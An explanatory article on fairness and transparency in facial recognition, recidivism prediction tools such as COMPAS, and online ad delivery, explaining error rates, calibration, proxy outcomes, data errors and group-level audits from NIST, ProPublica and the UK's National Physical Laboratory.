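# Fairness and transparency in facial recognition, recidivism prediction and online advertising: lessons for AI that evaluates people

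## Three kinds of system that judge people, and how their errors are counted

An evaluating system is software that identifies, scores, ranks or selects individual people, with consequences for them. Examples include credit scoring software and programs that sort job applications. Three kinds have an unusually full public record: facial recognition, tools that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and software that determines who sees an online ad. Between 2013 and 2019, academics, reporters and a US government laboratory tested all three and found that they treated groups of people unequally. The testers often couldn't look inside the software. The three kinds work in largely different ways, so each needs its own description.

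### Face matching

A face matcher compares two photographs and scores how alike the faces are. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) describe the steps in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software. A detector finds the face in each picture. A neural network then turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers that carries information about identity, and the program compares the two vectors to compute a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, which the operator can usually set, the system reports a match. The developers trained the network on labeled pictures, adjusting it to raise the score for two photographs of the same person and lower it for photographs of different people, until it could handle faces that were not in those pictures.

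In one-to-one use, or verification, somebody claims an identity and the system compares a new picture with the one on file. Phones and passport gates work this way. One-to-many use, or identification, compares one picture with a database, such as mugshots or driver's license photos. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), when the image is clear enough, the best programs find the right entry among 12 million people in 99.9 percent of searches, in under a second. Blurred stills from a shop camera are much harder to match.

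Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses, and the right setting depends on the use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a dispute over this choice. The American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition software at its default threshold of 80 percent and published the false matches. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99 percent for uses such as law enforcement.

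Some police searches have no effective threshold. In what Grother and colleagues call investigation, the operator sets the threshold to zero, and the system returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for someone to review, whether or not the person is in the database. British police search both with and without an effective threshold, according to a 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. For a search after a crime, the software lists the most similar images from a national database of more than 16.5 million facial records, and an operator checks them before investigators receive a name. Live cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Some forces set the threshold for these cameras at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and officers near the camera decide how to respond to an alert.

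The people being judged therefore range from the owner of a phone to everyone who walks down a certain street. After a missed match, a phone's owner has to try again, while a false match lets a stranger unlock the phone. In a police search, a false match harms the person who is wrongly identified. US police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he had not committed after a face search returned him as a possible match, and he spent 17 months in jail. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face searches in the United States by March 2026.

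### Recidivism scores

Recidivism means committing a new crime after an earlier one. The best-known tool for predicting it is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the US company Northpointe first developed in 1998. It uses a defendant's criminal file and answers to a questionnaire or interview. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the scale for violent recidivism uses five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with work and education. The program multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Higher ages lower the total substantially. In Northpointe's example, a man of 51 with five past arrests for violent or weapons offenses, the first arrest at 33, scores 3 out of 10. If he were 25, with a first arrest at 16, he would score 8.

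A separate scale for general recidivism relies mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and juvenile delinquency. Northpointe built it to predict a new misdemeanor or felony within two years.

The score is a rank, not a probability. Northpointe sorts a reference population of offenders by raw score and divides it into tenths, so a 4 means that roughly 60 percent of that population has higher raw scores and 30 percent has lower ones. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The same person can get a different score if the reference population changes, and a low score among very violent offenders does not necessarily mean a low risk of violence. Northpointe also cautions that the tool identifies high-risk groups and cannot tell which individuals will reoffend.

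Probation and parole officers used such tools to plan supervision and treatment before courts began using them. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, an investigation by a nonprofit newsroom, described scores informing decisions at every stage of the criminal justice system, starting with bond amounts. The Harvard Law Review's case note *State v. Loomis* (2017) called the tools increasingly common in presentence reports, the background documents that judges read before sentencing. In the case itself, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the sentencing judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. The judge ruled out probation, citing the risk tools, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision. The presentence report included a warning against using the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison. The judge later said that the sentence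 would have been the same without the scores.

A defendant with a wrongly high score may wait for trial in jail, or go to prison when probation would have been enough. A wrongly low score helps the defendant, but someone else may be harmed if the defendant reoffends.

### Ad delivery

An ad platform judges its users by predicting how each of them will respond to an ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) divides the advertising process into ad creation and ad delivery. During creation, the advertiser supplies the text and image, sets a budget and selects an audience (targeting). During delivery, the platform picks which members of that audience will see the ad. Whenever there is space to show a user an ad, the platform runs an automatic auction among all the ads whose audience includes that user.

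The highest bid in an online ad auction does not always win. Instagram, which like Facebook belongs to Meta, tells its users that the winning ad is the one with the highest "total value score." That score combines the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality and an estimate of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes a ranking by bids, campaign goals and quality score.

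A simplified auction with invented numbers shows the effect. An advertiser offers $1 per click on a job ad, and the platform predicts that 3 in 100 men and 1 in 100 women will click. Showing the ad once is then worth 3 cents if the user is a man and 1 cent if the user is a woman. The only competing ad is for shoes and is worth 2 cents for any user. Every man in the audience therefore sees the job ad and no woman does, although the advertiser asked to reach both. Real auctions have many bidders and finer predictions, so the job ad would reach proportionally more men than women, but rarely men alone. Budgets can also skew delivery. Ali and colleagues explain that advertisers compete harder for some users, and an ad with a small budget tends to lose the auctions for the more expensive users.

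The platform's software places the ad automatically, so no official reviews this prediction before it takes effect. A user who isn't shown the ad loses the chance to respond to it. That can matter a good deal when the ad is for a job, an apartment or a loan, though it hardly matters for shoes.

The user also cannot notice this loss. A man who is wrongly arrested knows that something has gone wrong, even if he doesn't yet know that a face search led the police to him. Loomis had a presentence report with his scores attached. A woman who never saw a job ad has no document to dispute and cannot compare her screen with her neighbor's. Each such loss is small compared with a night in jail, but it can happen to millions of people without producing one complaint. Evidence about ads has therefore come mostly from audits, which are tests of an evaluating system by its owner or by outsiders.

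### Counting errors

Suppose a recidivism tool scores 1,000 people, and a court treats everyone above a threshold as high risk. Two years later, somebody checks which of the 1,000 have a new arrest. The numbers here are invented.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group recorded in the data as having the predicted trait, here 200 of 1,000, or 20 percent. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags, here 100 of 800, or 12.5 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system does not flag, here 50 of 200, or 25 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the trait, here 150 of 250, or 60 percent.

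Each rate divides by a different total, and much of the confusion about these systems comes from mixing up the totals. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, which is his chance of being wrongly flagged. A judge deciding about a flagged defendant needs the positive predictive value, which is the chance that the flag is right. Overall accuracy is less useful to either of them. The tool above classifies 850 of 1,000 people correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would still classify 800 correctly.

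A change in the base rate can change positive predictive value even if the two error rates stay the same. If only 40 of the 1,000 people were arrested again, a tool that still missed 25 percent of them would correctly flag 30. It would also wrongly flag 12.5 percent of the other 960, which is 120 people. Only 30 of the 150 flags would be right, so positive predictive value would fall from 60 percent to 20 percent.

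Live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police shows how the same mistakes can produce two different error rates. According to a POST briefing, the cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, so about one alert in 200 was wrong. The briefing also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003 percent, which implies that the ten wrong alerts came from roughly three million scanned faces. Both rates are sound, but the first is a share of alerts and the second is a share of faces scanned. Neither shows how many wanted people walked past the cameras unrecognized, because those misses leave no record.

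A table like this needs a right answer to compare with the prediction. In face matching, the right answer is whether two photographs show the same person. In recidivism prediction, it comes from arrest records years later. Ad delivery has no agreed right answer about who should have seen an ad, so auditors compare the groups that did see it.

### Terms for comparing groups

Error rates describe what happens on either side of a threshold, while calibration concerns the score itself. A tool is calibrated if a given score corresponds to the same observed probability in every group. If 55 percent of men with a score of 7 are arrested again, and so are 55 percent of women with a score of 7, the tool is calibrated by sex at that score. COMPAS can be tested this way even though its scores are ranks. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* estimates that in Broward County,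 Florida, 61.2 percent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women. The rating therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. If the county kept Northpointe's default settings, they may be part of the reason, because they rank women against a reference population of women and men against one of men.

Some face matchers attach a confidence level to each match, but the Federation of American Scientists warns that this figure may not correspond to the probability that the match is right.

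US discrimination law adds two terms. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, whatever the intention. Facebook's ad system can illustrate both. In 2016, ProPublica reporters ran housing ads that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities," according to Ali and colleagues. An advertiser who did this in earnest would be deliberately sorting people by ethnicity, which is disparate treatment. The advertiser in the invented auction asked for both men and women, so a complaint about its lopsided audience would be one of disparate impact.

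### Four meanings of transparency

People who ask for transparency may want to know whether a system is in use, how it works, how well it performs, or why it produced a certain result for one person. An organization can provide one of these and withhold the rest.

According to POST, British police must make the public aware when live facial recognition cameras are running, except when there is a critical and urgent threat. This requirement followed a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling against covert use. Passers-by learn nothing about the software from this notice.

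Northpointe disclosed only part of how COMPAS works. Its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* lists the five inputs to the violence scale and prints the formula, but with the letter *w* in place of each weight. Loomis knew that the court had his COMPAS scores and what they were, but he objected that he could not challenge their accuracy while the company kept the method secret.

A system's performance can be measured even when its method is secret. For the 2019 NIST study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photographs and counted the errors, without needing the developers' designs.

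An explanation of a single result can be true and still leave out the part that matters. Instagram's "Why you're seeing this ad" feature gives users details about whom the advertiser wants to reach, but it does not explain the auction, where the platform's own prediction helped to pick this user over others in the same audience.

### From 2013 to 2019

Latanya Sweeney published her study of Google's ads in 2013, and Amit Datta and colleagues published experiments on the same company's ad system in 2015. In 2016 ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, about COMPAS, then the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided the Loomis case, and later that year ProPublica tested housing ads on Facebook. *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, followed in 2018. It tested programs that classify a face as male or female, but critics of face matching often cited it as if it had tested face matching. In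 2019 Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker published their study of ads for careers in science and technology, and Ali and colleagues published a study of Facebook's ad delivery. That December Grother and colleagues released the NIST results. They had set out to measure in face recognition what earlier researchers had measured in gender classification.

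## Checking what the system predicts, and how well

Before comparing groups, the assessor checks whether the software was built to predict what its user needs to know. A judge setting bail needs to know whether the defendant will return to court and whether he will harm anyone before trial. The COMPAS general recidivism scale covers two years and includes misdemeanors, so a high score may reflect the chance of a shoplifting charge 18 months later, which matters little for bail.

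Courts have no record of who commits crimes, only of arrests, charges and convictions. An arrest is a proxy outcome, a recorded event used in place of the one we want to predict. Ad platforms that optimize for clicks also rely on a proxy, but face matching mostly avoids this problem.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Suppose that 40 percent of the people in each of two groups commit a new crime. Police arrest 50 percent of the offenders in one group and 60 percent of those in the other, so the records show rearrest rates of 20 percent and 24 percent. A tool that predicted these rates exactly would rate the second group a fifth riskier, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. An auditor who checked the scores against arrest records would find them calibrated, because the records contain the same distortion as the scores. More arrest records would not reveal the distortion, so the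 auditor needs evidence about crimes that led to no arrest.

There is good reason to expect such a distortion for minor offenses. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, cite ample evidence that members of racial minorities are more likely to be arrested, especially for drug and traffic offenses, which police find by actively looking for them. Sharad Goel, a computational social scientist, says in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend* that rearrest for low-level crime depends on where the police are, and that they concentrate on minority neighborhoods.

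Defenders of arrest data reply that violent crime is different. Recent tests of recidivism tools have mostly used arrests for violence. The racial mix of violent offenders that victims report in surveys roughly matches the mix among people arrested for violence. Earlier studies of violent crimes known to the police found that officers arrested Black offenders less often than White ones. Officers also have much less discretion over arrests for violence than over arrests for minor offenses.

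Fogliato and colleagues tested this defense on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or White. Overall, 56 percent of the incidents with a White offender led to an arrest, compared with 42 percent of those with a Black offender.

| Offense | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
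|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

The gap is the opposite of the one critics of arrest data usually describe, and much of it comes from geography. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 percent led to an arrest, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for about half of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5 percent of those with a White offender, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases of less serious violence against Black victims, and that communities with little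 trust in the police may cooperate less.

The defense is partly right. These figures provide no evidence that arrests for violence exaggerate the share of offenders who are Black, but the same crime was twice as likely to lead to an arrest in one city as in another in the same state. A tool trained on Tennessee's arrests would tend to understate the risk posed by the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis. It could also understate the risk posed by people who commit rape, since only about a quarter of reported rapes led to an arrest. Tools like COMPAS also use past arrests as inputs, so uneven arrest rates can distort both the prediction and the outcome used to check it. The FBI data also omit crimes that police never hear about. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019, according to a national survey estimate.

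### Defendants whose outcome nobody sees

A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime on the street, so the developer of a bail tool never learns what jailed defendants would have done if released. In machine learning this is called the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or label, is recorded only for the defendants whom judges released.

Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and detains the other 300. Of those released, 140 (20 percent) are arrested again within two years. If the detained defendants would have had the same rate after release, the rate for all 1,000 would be 20 percent. If their rate would have been 60 percent, the overall rate would be 32 percent. The court can't tell from its records which is correct, because it did not release those 300 defendants.

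Judges see things that never reach the database, so developers cannot safely fill in the missing outcomes for jailed defendants by assuming they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If a judge jails every young man who makes threats in court and releases the others, the developer's data will show outcomes only for the calmer young men, and the tool will give a low risk score to the next young man who makes threats. Judges can also jail people for bad reasons, and the records will not show that those people would have stayed out of trouble.

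### Errors in the COMPAS data

Outcomes can also be missing because the researcher stopped following people too soon. ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014 and followed the defendants' records until the end of March 2016. It could follow someone scored in December 2014 for only about 15 months, which is too short to show that the person went two years without a new arrest. ProPublica correctly dropped the late-scored people who had no new arrest, but it kept those who had one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found 998 such people in a file of 7,214 and recalculated the results without them.

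| Measure | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% |

These figures treat medium and high scores as predictions of rearrest. The false positive rate did not change, because it depends only on people without a new arrest, and all 998 people had a new arrest. The false negative rate barely changed, because the 998 had much the same scores as the other people with a new arrest. So ProPublica's finding that false positive rates differed between Black and White defendants, which is at the center of the dispute over COMPAS and race, still holds after the correction. The correction did change the positive predictive value. After it, nearly half of the flagged defendants had no new arrest.

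Barenstein found the mistake three years after ProPublica's investigation, when the data had become perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness. Northpointe had also missed it when using the same file to answer ProPublica. Using a single cutoff date for everybody prevents this error. In *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*, Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025) built a tool from UK police records and dropped all 154,658 convictions that were too recent to follow up.

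Even with the cutoff corrected, the COMPAS data are a poor test of new methods. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that datasets of this kind can contain many measurement biases and errors, and that results on them support only limited claims about real courts. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists their objections, which include unreliable records of race, racial bias in the inputs and selective labels. It still reports results on COMPAS so that readers can compare them with those of an earlier method. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) repeats the advice not to use COMPAS data to demonstrate new fairness methods. A buyer should give little weight to a vendor's good result on this dataset, which comes from one Florida county more than a decade ago.

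### When the arrests happen

A yes-or-no outcome after two years also ignores the date of the arrest. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) used the dates to draw curves for each COMPAS risk category, showing the share of Black and White defendants who still had no new arrest as time passed. They then tested whether the curves differed. This method, survival analysis, counts each person for as long as the records cover them. It can therefore include people who returned to custody for something like a missed probation meeting, even though we can't know whether they would otherwise have been arrested again.

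Han and colleagues found no significant difference in how soon Black and White defendants were rearrested within the medium-risk and high-risk categories. In the low-risk category, they found none for about seven months. After that, Black defendants were rearrested sooner than White defendants, which an audit with a six-month follow-up would have missed.

Han and colleagues think the likely cause is unequal access to housing, jobs and support, which builds up over time, but they had no data to test this. They also assume that the risk category captures everything relevant about the defendant at the time of scoring. If it doesn't, the gap could come from information that COMPAS leaves out. Differences in policing could also produce the gap, since the outcome is an arrest. The first seven months are weak evidence of equality, because few people have a new arrest that early and a small gap would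 be hard to detect.

### How well, and compared with what

An accuracy of 65 percent is hard to judge without a comparison. In Barenstein's corrected file, a rule predicting that no one would be rearrested would have been right 63.8 percent of the time, two points below COMPAS.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with untrained people in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They drew 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's file and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 short descriptions giving a defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. After every answer, participants learned whether they had been right. *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods* (Bansak, 2019) reports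 that individuals were right 62 percent of the time on average, ranging from 38 to 80 percent. A majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67 percent of the time, against 65.2 percent for COMPAS. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes this difference as statistically insignificant.

Dressel and Farid also built a simple model, using only age and number of prior convictions, that was right 67 percent of the time. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports a similar result from Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University, whose rules used age, sex and prior convictions and would fit on a business card. Dressel and Farid had written that COMPAS predicts from 137 inputs. Its vendor, Northpointe, by then renamed equivant, disputed this in its *Official Response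 to Science Advances*. Most of those inputs concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. The correction is fair, but it gives a court no reason to pay for COMPAS when a model using two facts from the case file can match its accuracy.

The comparison with people drew stronger objections. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argued that the experiment gave its participants two advantages over judges. The participants saw only facts that predict recidivism, while a judge reads a thick file that also contains many irrelevant ones. They also got feedback after each answer, while judges rarely learn what became of the people they sentenced.

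Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 participants and four sets of cases, randomly assigning people to receive feedback or not. On Dressel and Farid's cases they got nearly the same result, with accuracy of 64 percent for people with feedback, 62 percent for people without it and 65 percent for COMPAS. In another task, participants predicted arrests for violent crime, which occurred for only 11 percent of the defendants. COMPAS was 89 percent accurate, compared with 83 percent for people with feedback and 60 percent for people without it. Participants predicted far too many of these arrests, even though Lin and colleagues had repeatedly told them how rare they were.

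The 89 percent accuracy is no better than predicting that nobody will be arrested for a violent crime. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and tools ranked defendants by risk. For one set of cases assessed with another tool, the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised), they gave participants ten more facts about each person, such as work history and drug use. These facts improved the statistical models' predictions but not the participants'. The half of the group that participants rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who later reoffended, compared with 74 percent for the half the LSI-R rated riskiest and about 50 percent for a random half.

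Farid replied in Scientific American that judges and probation officers accumulate years of knowledge, so people who got feedback are the fairer comparison. His argument would be stronger if judges regularly found out whether their predictions came true. Without that feedback, experience may not correct a habit of overestimating risk. Bansak found that when nearly all 20 people in a majority vote agreed, they tended to be overconfident, and the probabilities from two statistical models came closer to what happened. On balance, the evidence favors statistical prediction over unaided people, at least when outcomes are rare and feedback is missing. It supports COMPAS much less, because simple models did as well or slightly better on the same cases.

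Newer tools may rank people somewhat better than COMPAS. A common measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the machine-learning studies that Verrey and colleagues reviewed in 2025, the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. They cite guidance that calls 0.71 or more excellent, although a tool at 0.71 gives the higher score to the person who does not reoffend in about 29 of 100 such pairs. The figures are hard to compare because some studies predicted arrests, one predicted charges and most predicted convictions, over periods ranging from two years to indefinite.

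### An algorithm against New York's judges

Unlike these experiments, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, tested judges, using the records of about 758,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates. They then simulated release decisions based on its predictions. With as many people jailed as under the judges, missed court dates fell by up to 24.7 percent. The number of people jailed could instead be cut by up to 41.9 percent without any increase in missed court dates.

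Selective labels are the main threat to this result, because the model might release people whom judges had jailed for good but unrecorded reasons. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by comparing strict and lenient judges who heard similar cases. Outcomes were on record for the defendants whom lenient judges had released, so the researchers used the model to select additional people to jail from this group until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. Jailing the people the model selected would have prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' decisions did.

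This is the strongest case that an algorithm can outdo judges on both counts, much stronger than the contests with online workers. The largest gains still depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released, and on the model's choices taking effect, whereas real judges can overrule a score. The study also tested a model built for one decision in one city, so its results don't show that a commercial tool built for another purpose works as well.

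### Questions to answer in writing

Before any fairness test, an assessor should have written answers to these questions from the developer or from the organization that uses the system:

- What decision will the output inform, and over what period does the prediction matter?
- Which recorded event counts as the outcome, and who records it?
- How often does the real event happen without a record, and does that vary by place or group? If nobody knows, the answer should say so.
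- Whose outcomes are missing because of an earlier decision, and what did the developer assume about them?
- How long did the developer follow each person, and did the same cutoff apply to people with and without the outcome?
- What was the base rate, and how well did a constant prediction and a two-input rule do on the same people?
- How accurate are the people who would otherwise make the decision, on the same cases and with the information they normally have?
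- How much worse is one kind of error than the other? Verrey and colleagues mention an agency that considered paroling one future murderer as costly as wrongly keeping ten low-risk people in prison.
- Who has tested the tool besides its developer, and on whom? ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 US risk tools, most of which had been through only one or two validity studies.

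## Testing error rates by group: facial recognition

A tester who took the photographs knows which of them show the same person, so a face matcher is easier to check than a recidivism tool. A test of one-to-many search has six steps:

1. Collect photographs of people whose identity, sex, age and ethnicity are on record, with at least two pictures of each person.
2. Build a database that holds one picture of each of them, mixed with many pictures of other people (fillers).
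3. Search the database with the remaining pictures. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of these searches that return the right person above the threshold. The rest are misses.
4. Take each person's own picture out of the database and search again. Every match is now false, and the share of searches that return one is the false positive identification rate (FPIR).
5. Apply the same threshold to everybody.
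6. Report both rates for each group and for combinations of groups, such as Black women, with the number of people behind each rate.

Researchers often skip the fifth step. Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies set a separate threshold for each group, so that every group has the same false positive rate, and then compare the misses. A working system usually has one threshold, because nobody knows in advance who will be in the picture. Two groups that look equal in such a study may therefore have very different false positive rates when the system is in use.

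A test can also make the software seem more accurate than it is by comparing people who look nothing alike. Grother and colleagues cite a US Department of Homeland Security study of a leading commercial algorithm. Pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race produced about a hundred times as many false matches as pairing strangers at random.

### Gender Shades and the 2019 NIST study

In *Gender Shades*, the best-known test of face software by group, Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial programs that label faces as male or female were least accurate for women with darker skin. Their lasting contribution was to report errors for combinations of sex and skin type, since an average for all women would have hidden much of the problem. The vendors later improved their programs.

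These results are weak evidence of how accurately software identifies people, because a gender classifier sorts faces into categories that its developer built in, which a face matcher doesn't have. Software could misclassify a woman as a man and still match her correctly to her passport photo.

In the 2019 study of matching, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms on US mugshots, visa photos, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, and photos taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photos, they used country of birth instead, limited to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

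False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the immigration portraits, the rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had more false matches than men, typically two to five times as many in one-to-one comparisons. Children and old people had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

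Miss rates varied much less between groups than false positive rates did, usually by less than a factor of three, and which groups had more misses depended on the photographs. Black people had the lowest miss rates in mugshots, which police take under standardized lighting. In border pictures, which are taken more hastily, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher miss rates than others. Better photography can therefore reduce misses, but the gaps in false positives appeared even in good portraits.

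The study did not investigate causes, but it found that several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that the gaps depend on which faces developers use to train their algorithms.

### The industry's reply, and NIST's current tables

Defenders of the industry answered that the study did not describe the best products. Four years after it appeared, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition NIST fake news or old views* complained that people in policy debates kept misrepresenting it as evidence of alarming bias in modern algorithms. The study supports part of this reply. Grother and colleagues named a few developers, including Idemia and NEC, whose one-to-many algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups. By many measures, NEC's algorithm was the most accurate they had tested. But these developers were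 exceptions among 99, and the result concerned searches of a database, not one-to-one comparisons such as unlocking a phone.

NIST still tests new algorithms and publishes the results by group. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains the tables for one-to-many search. The test database holds photos taken at borders of about 350,000 people from four regions, and the searches use better portraits taken at application offices. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2 percent of searches for East European women who are not in the database return a false match. It then tests the other groups at the same threshold.

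In one example NIST highlights, the rate for East Asian women is about 200 times as high, at roughly 40 percent of searches. In another, the rate for West African women is 19 times as high. NIST also highlights results where no group's rate is more than three times that of East European women.

The makeup of the database affects these ratios. It contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. Because false matches occur mostly within a group, a search for an East Asian woman has over three times as many opportunities for a false match as a search for an East European woman, and a search for a West African woman has fewer than half as many. After adjusting for this, the 19-fold gap between West African and East European women grows to about 50-fold per comparison of two faces. NIST warns against applying the raw rates to other databases.

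NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes separate tables for one-to-one comparisons. The tables divide people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex, and the threshold is set so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons of similar people give a false match overall. An overall rate like this can combine very different rates for different groups. For one algorithm NIST uses as an example, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

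NIST concludes that today's leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still distribute their errors unevenly across demographic groups, although some do not and some developers have reduced the gaps since 2019. So the industry's reply is true of some products, and a buyer has to find out which. Marketing is a poor guide; for example, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that NIST's latest results put it first in most scenarios and in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives. Those claims compare it with competitors, but a buyer needs the actual rates for each group at the threshold it plans to use.

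### The test of Britain's police database

British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the database's search software, made by Cognitec.

The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The pictures included custody-style portraits, snapshots from a phone and a camera, and selfies. The laboratory filled out the database with about 180,000 real custody pictures from London's Metropolitan Police, about 30,000 for each sex in each of three ethnic groups. "Asian" here mostly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

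With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Differences between groups appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold, which on this software runs from 0 to 1.

| Group | FPIR at 0.7 | FPIR at 0.8 | FPIR at 0.9 | TPIR at 0.8 | TPIR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
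| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software found nearly everyone of every ethnicity who was in the database, but almost all the false matches came from searches for Black and Asian people. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software missed 2 percent of Asian, 9 percent of White and 13 percent of Black subjects. Raising the threshold moved the inequality from false matches to misses. A vendor could truthfully report equal results by publishing only the false matches at 0.9, or only the correct matches at 0.8.

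Testing combinations of race and gender also matters. The 5.5 percent for Black subjects at 0.8 is an average of 9.9 percent for women and 0.4 percent for men. At 0.9, the software missed Black men most often, though their difference from Black women fell just short of statistical significance.

An intermediate threshold, 0.85, did better than either. The overall TPIR was 97.4 percent. Among these groups, the highest FPIR was 1.2 percent, for Black women, and the lowest TPIR was 95.3 percent, for Black men. An operator who tests only two settings may miss one that leaves both gaps fairly small.

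### How many false matches lie behind a rate

At a threshold of 0.8, the rate for Black subjects is over 100 times the rate for White subjects. At 0.75 it is about 10 times as high, and at 0.7 about four times. All three ratios come from the same software and the same pictures, so a ratio means little without its threshold.

The largest ratio is also the least reliable, because the White figure probably reflects false matches for only one volunteer, and perhaps in only one search. White volunteers were 168 of the 401, so they account for about 1,600 of the searches for people not in the database. One false match in 1,600 searches would be 0.06 percent, which is more than the published 0.04 percent. The laboratory could have reached a lower figure by averaging the volunteers' individual rates, because some volunteers supplied more pictures than others. The standard error, a measure of the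 uncertainty in the average, is also 0.04 percent, as it would be if one volunteer accounted for all of the group's false matches.

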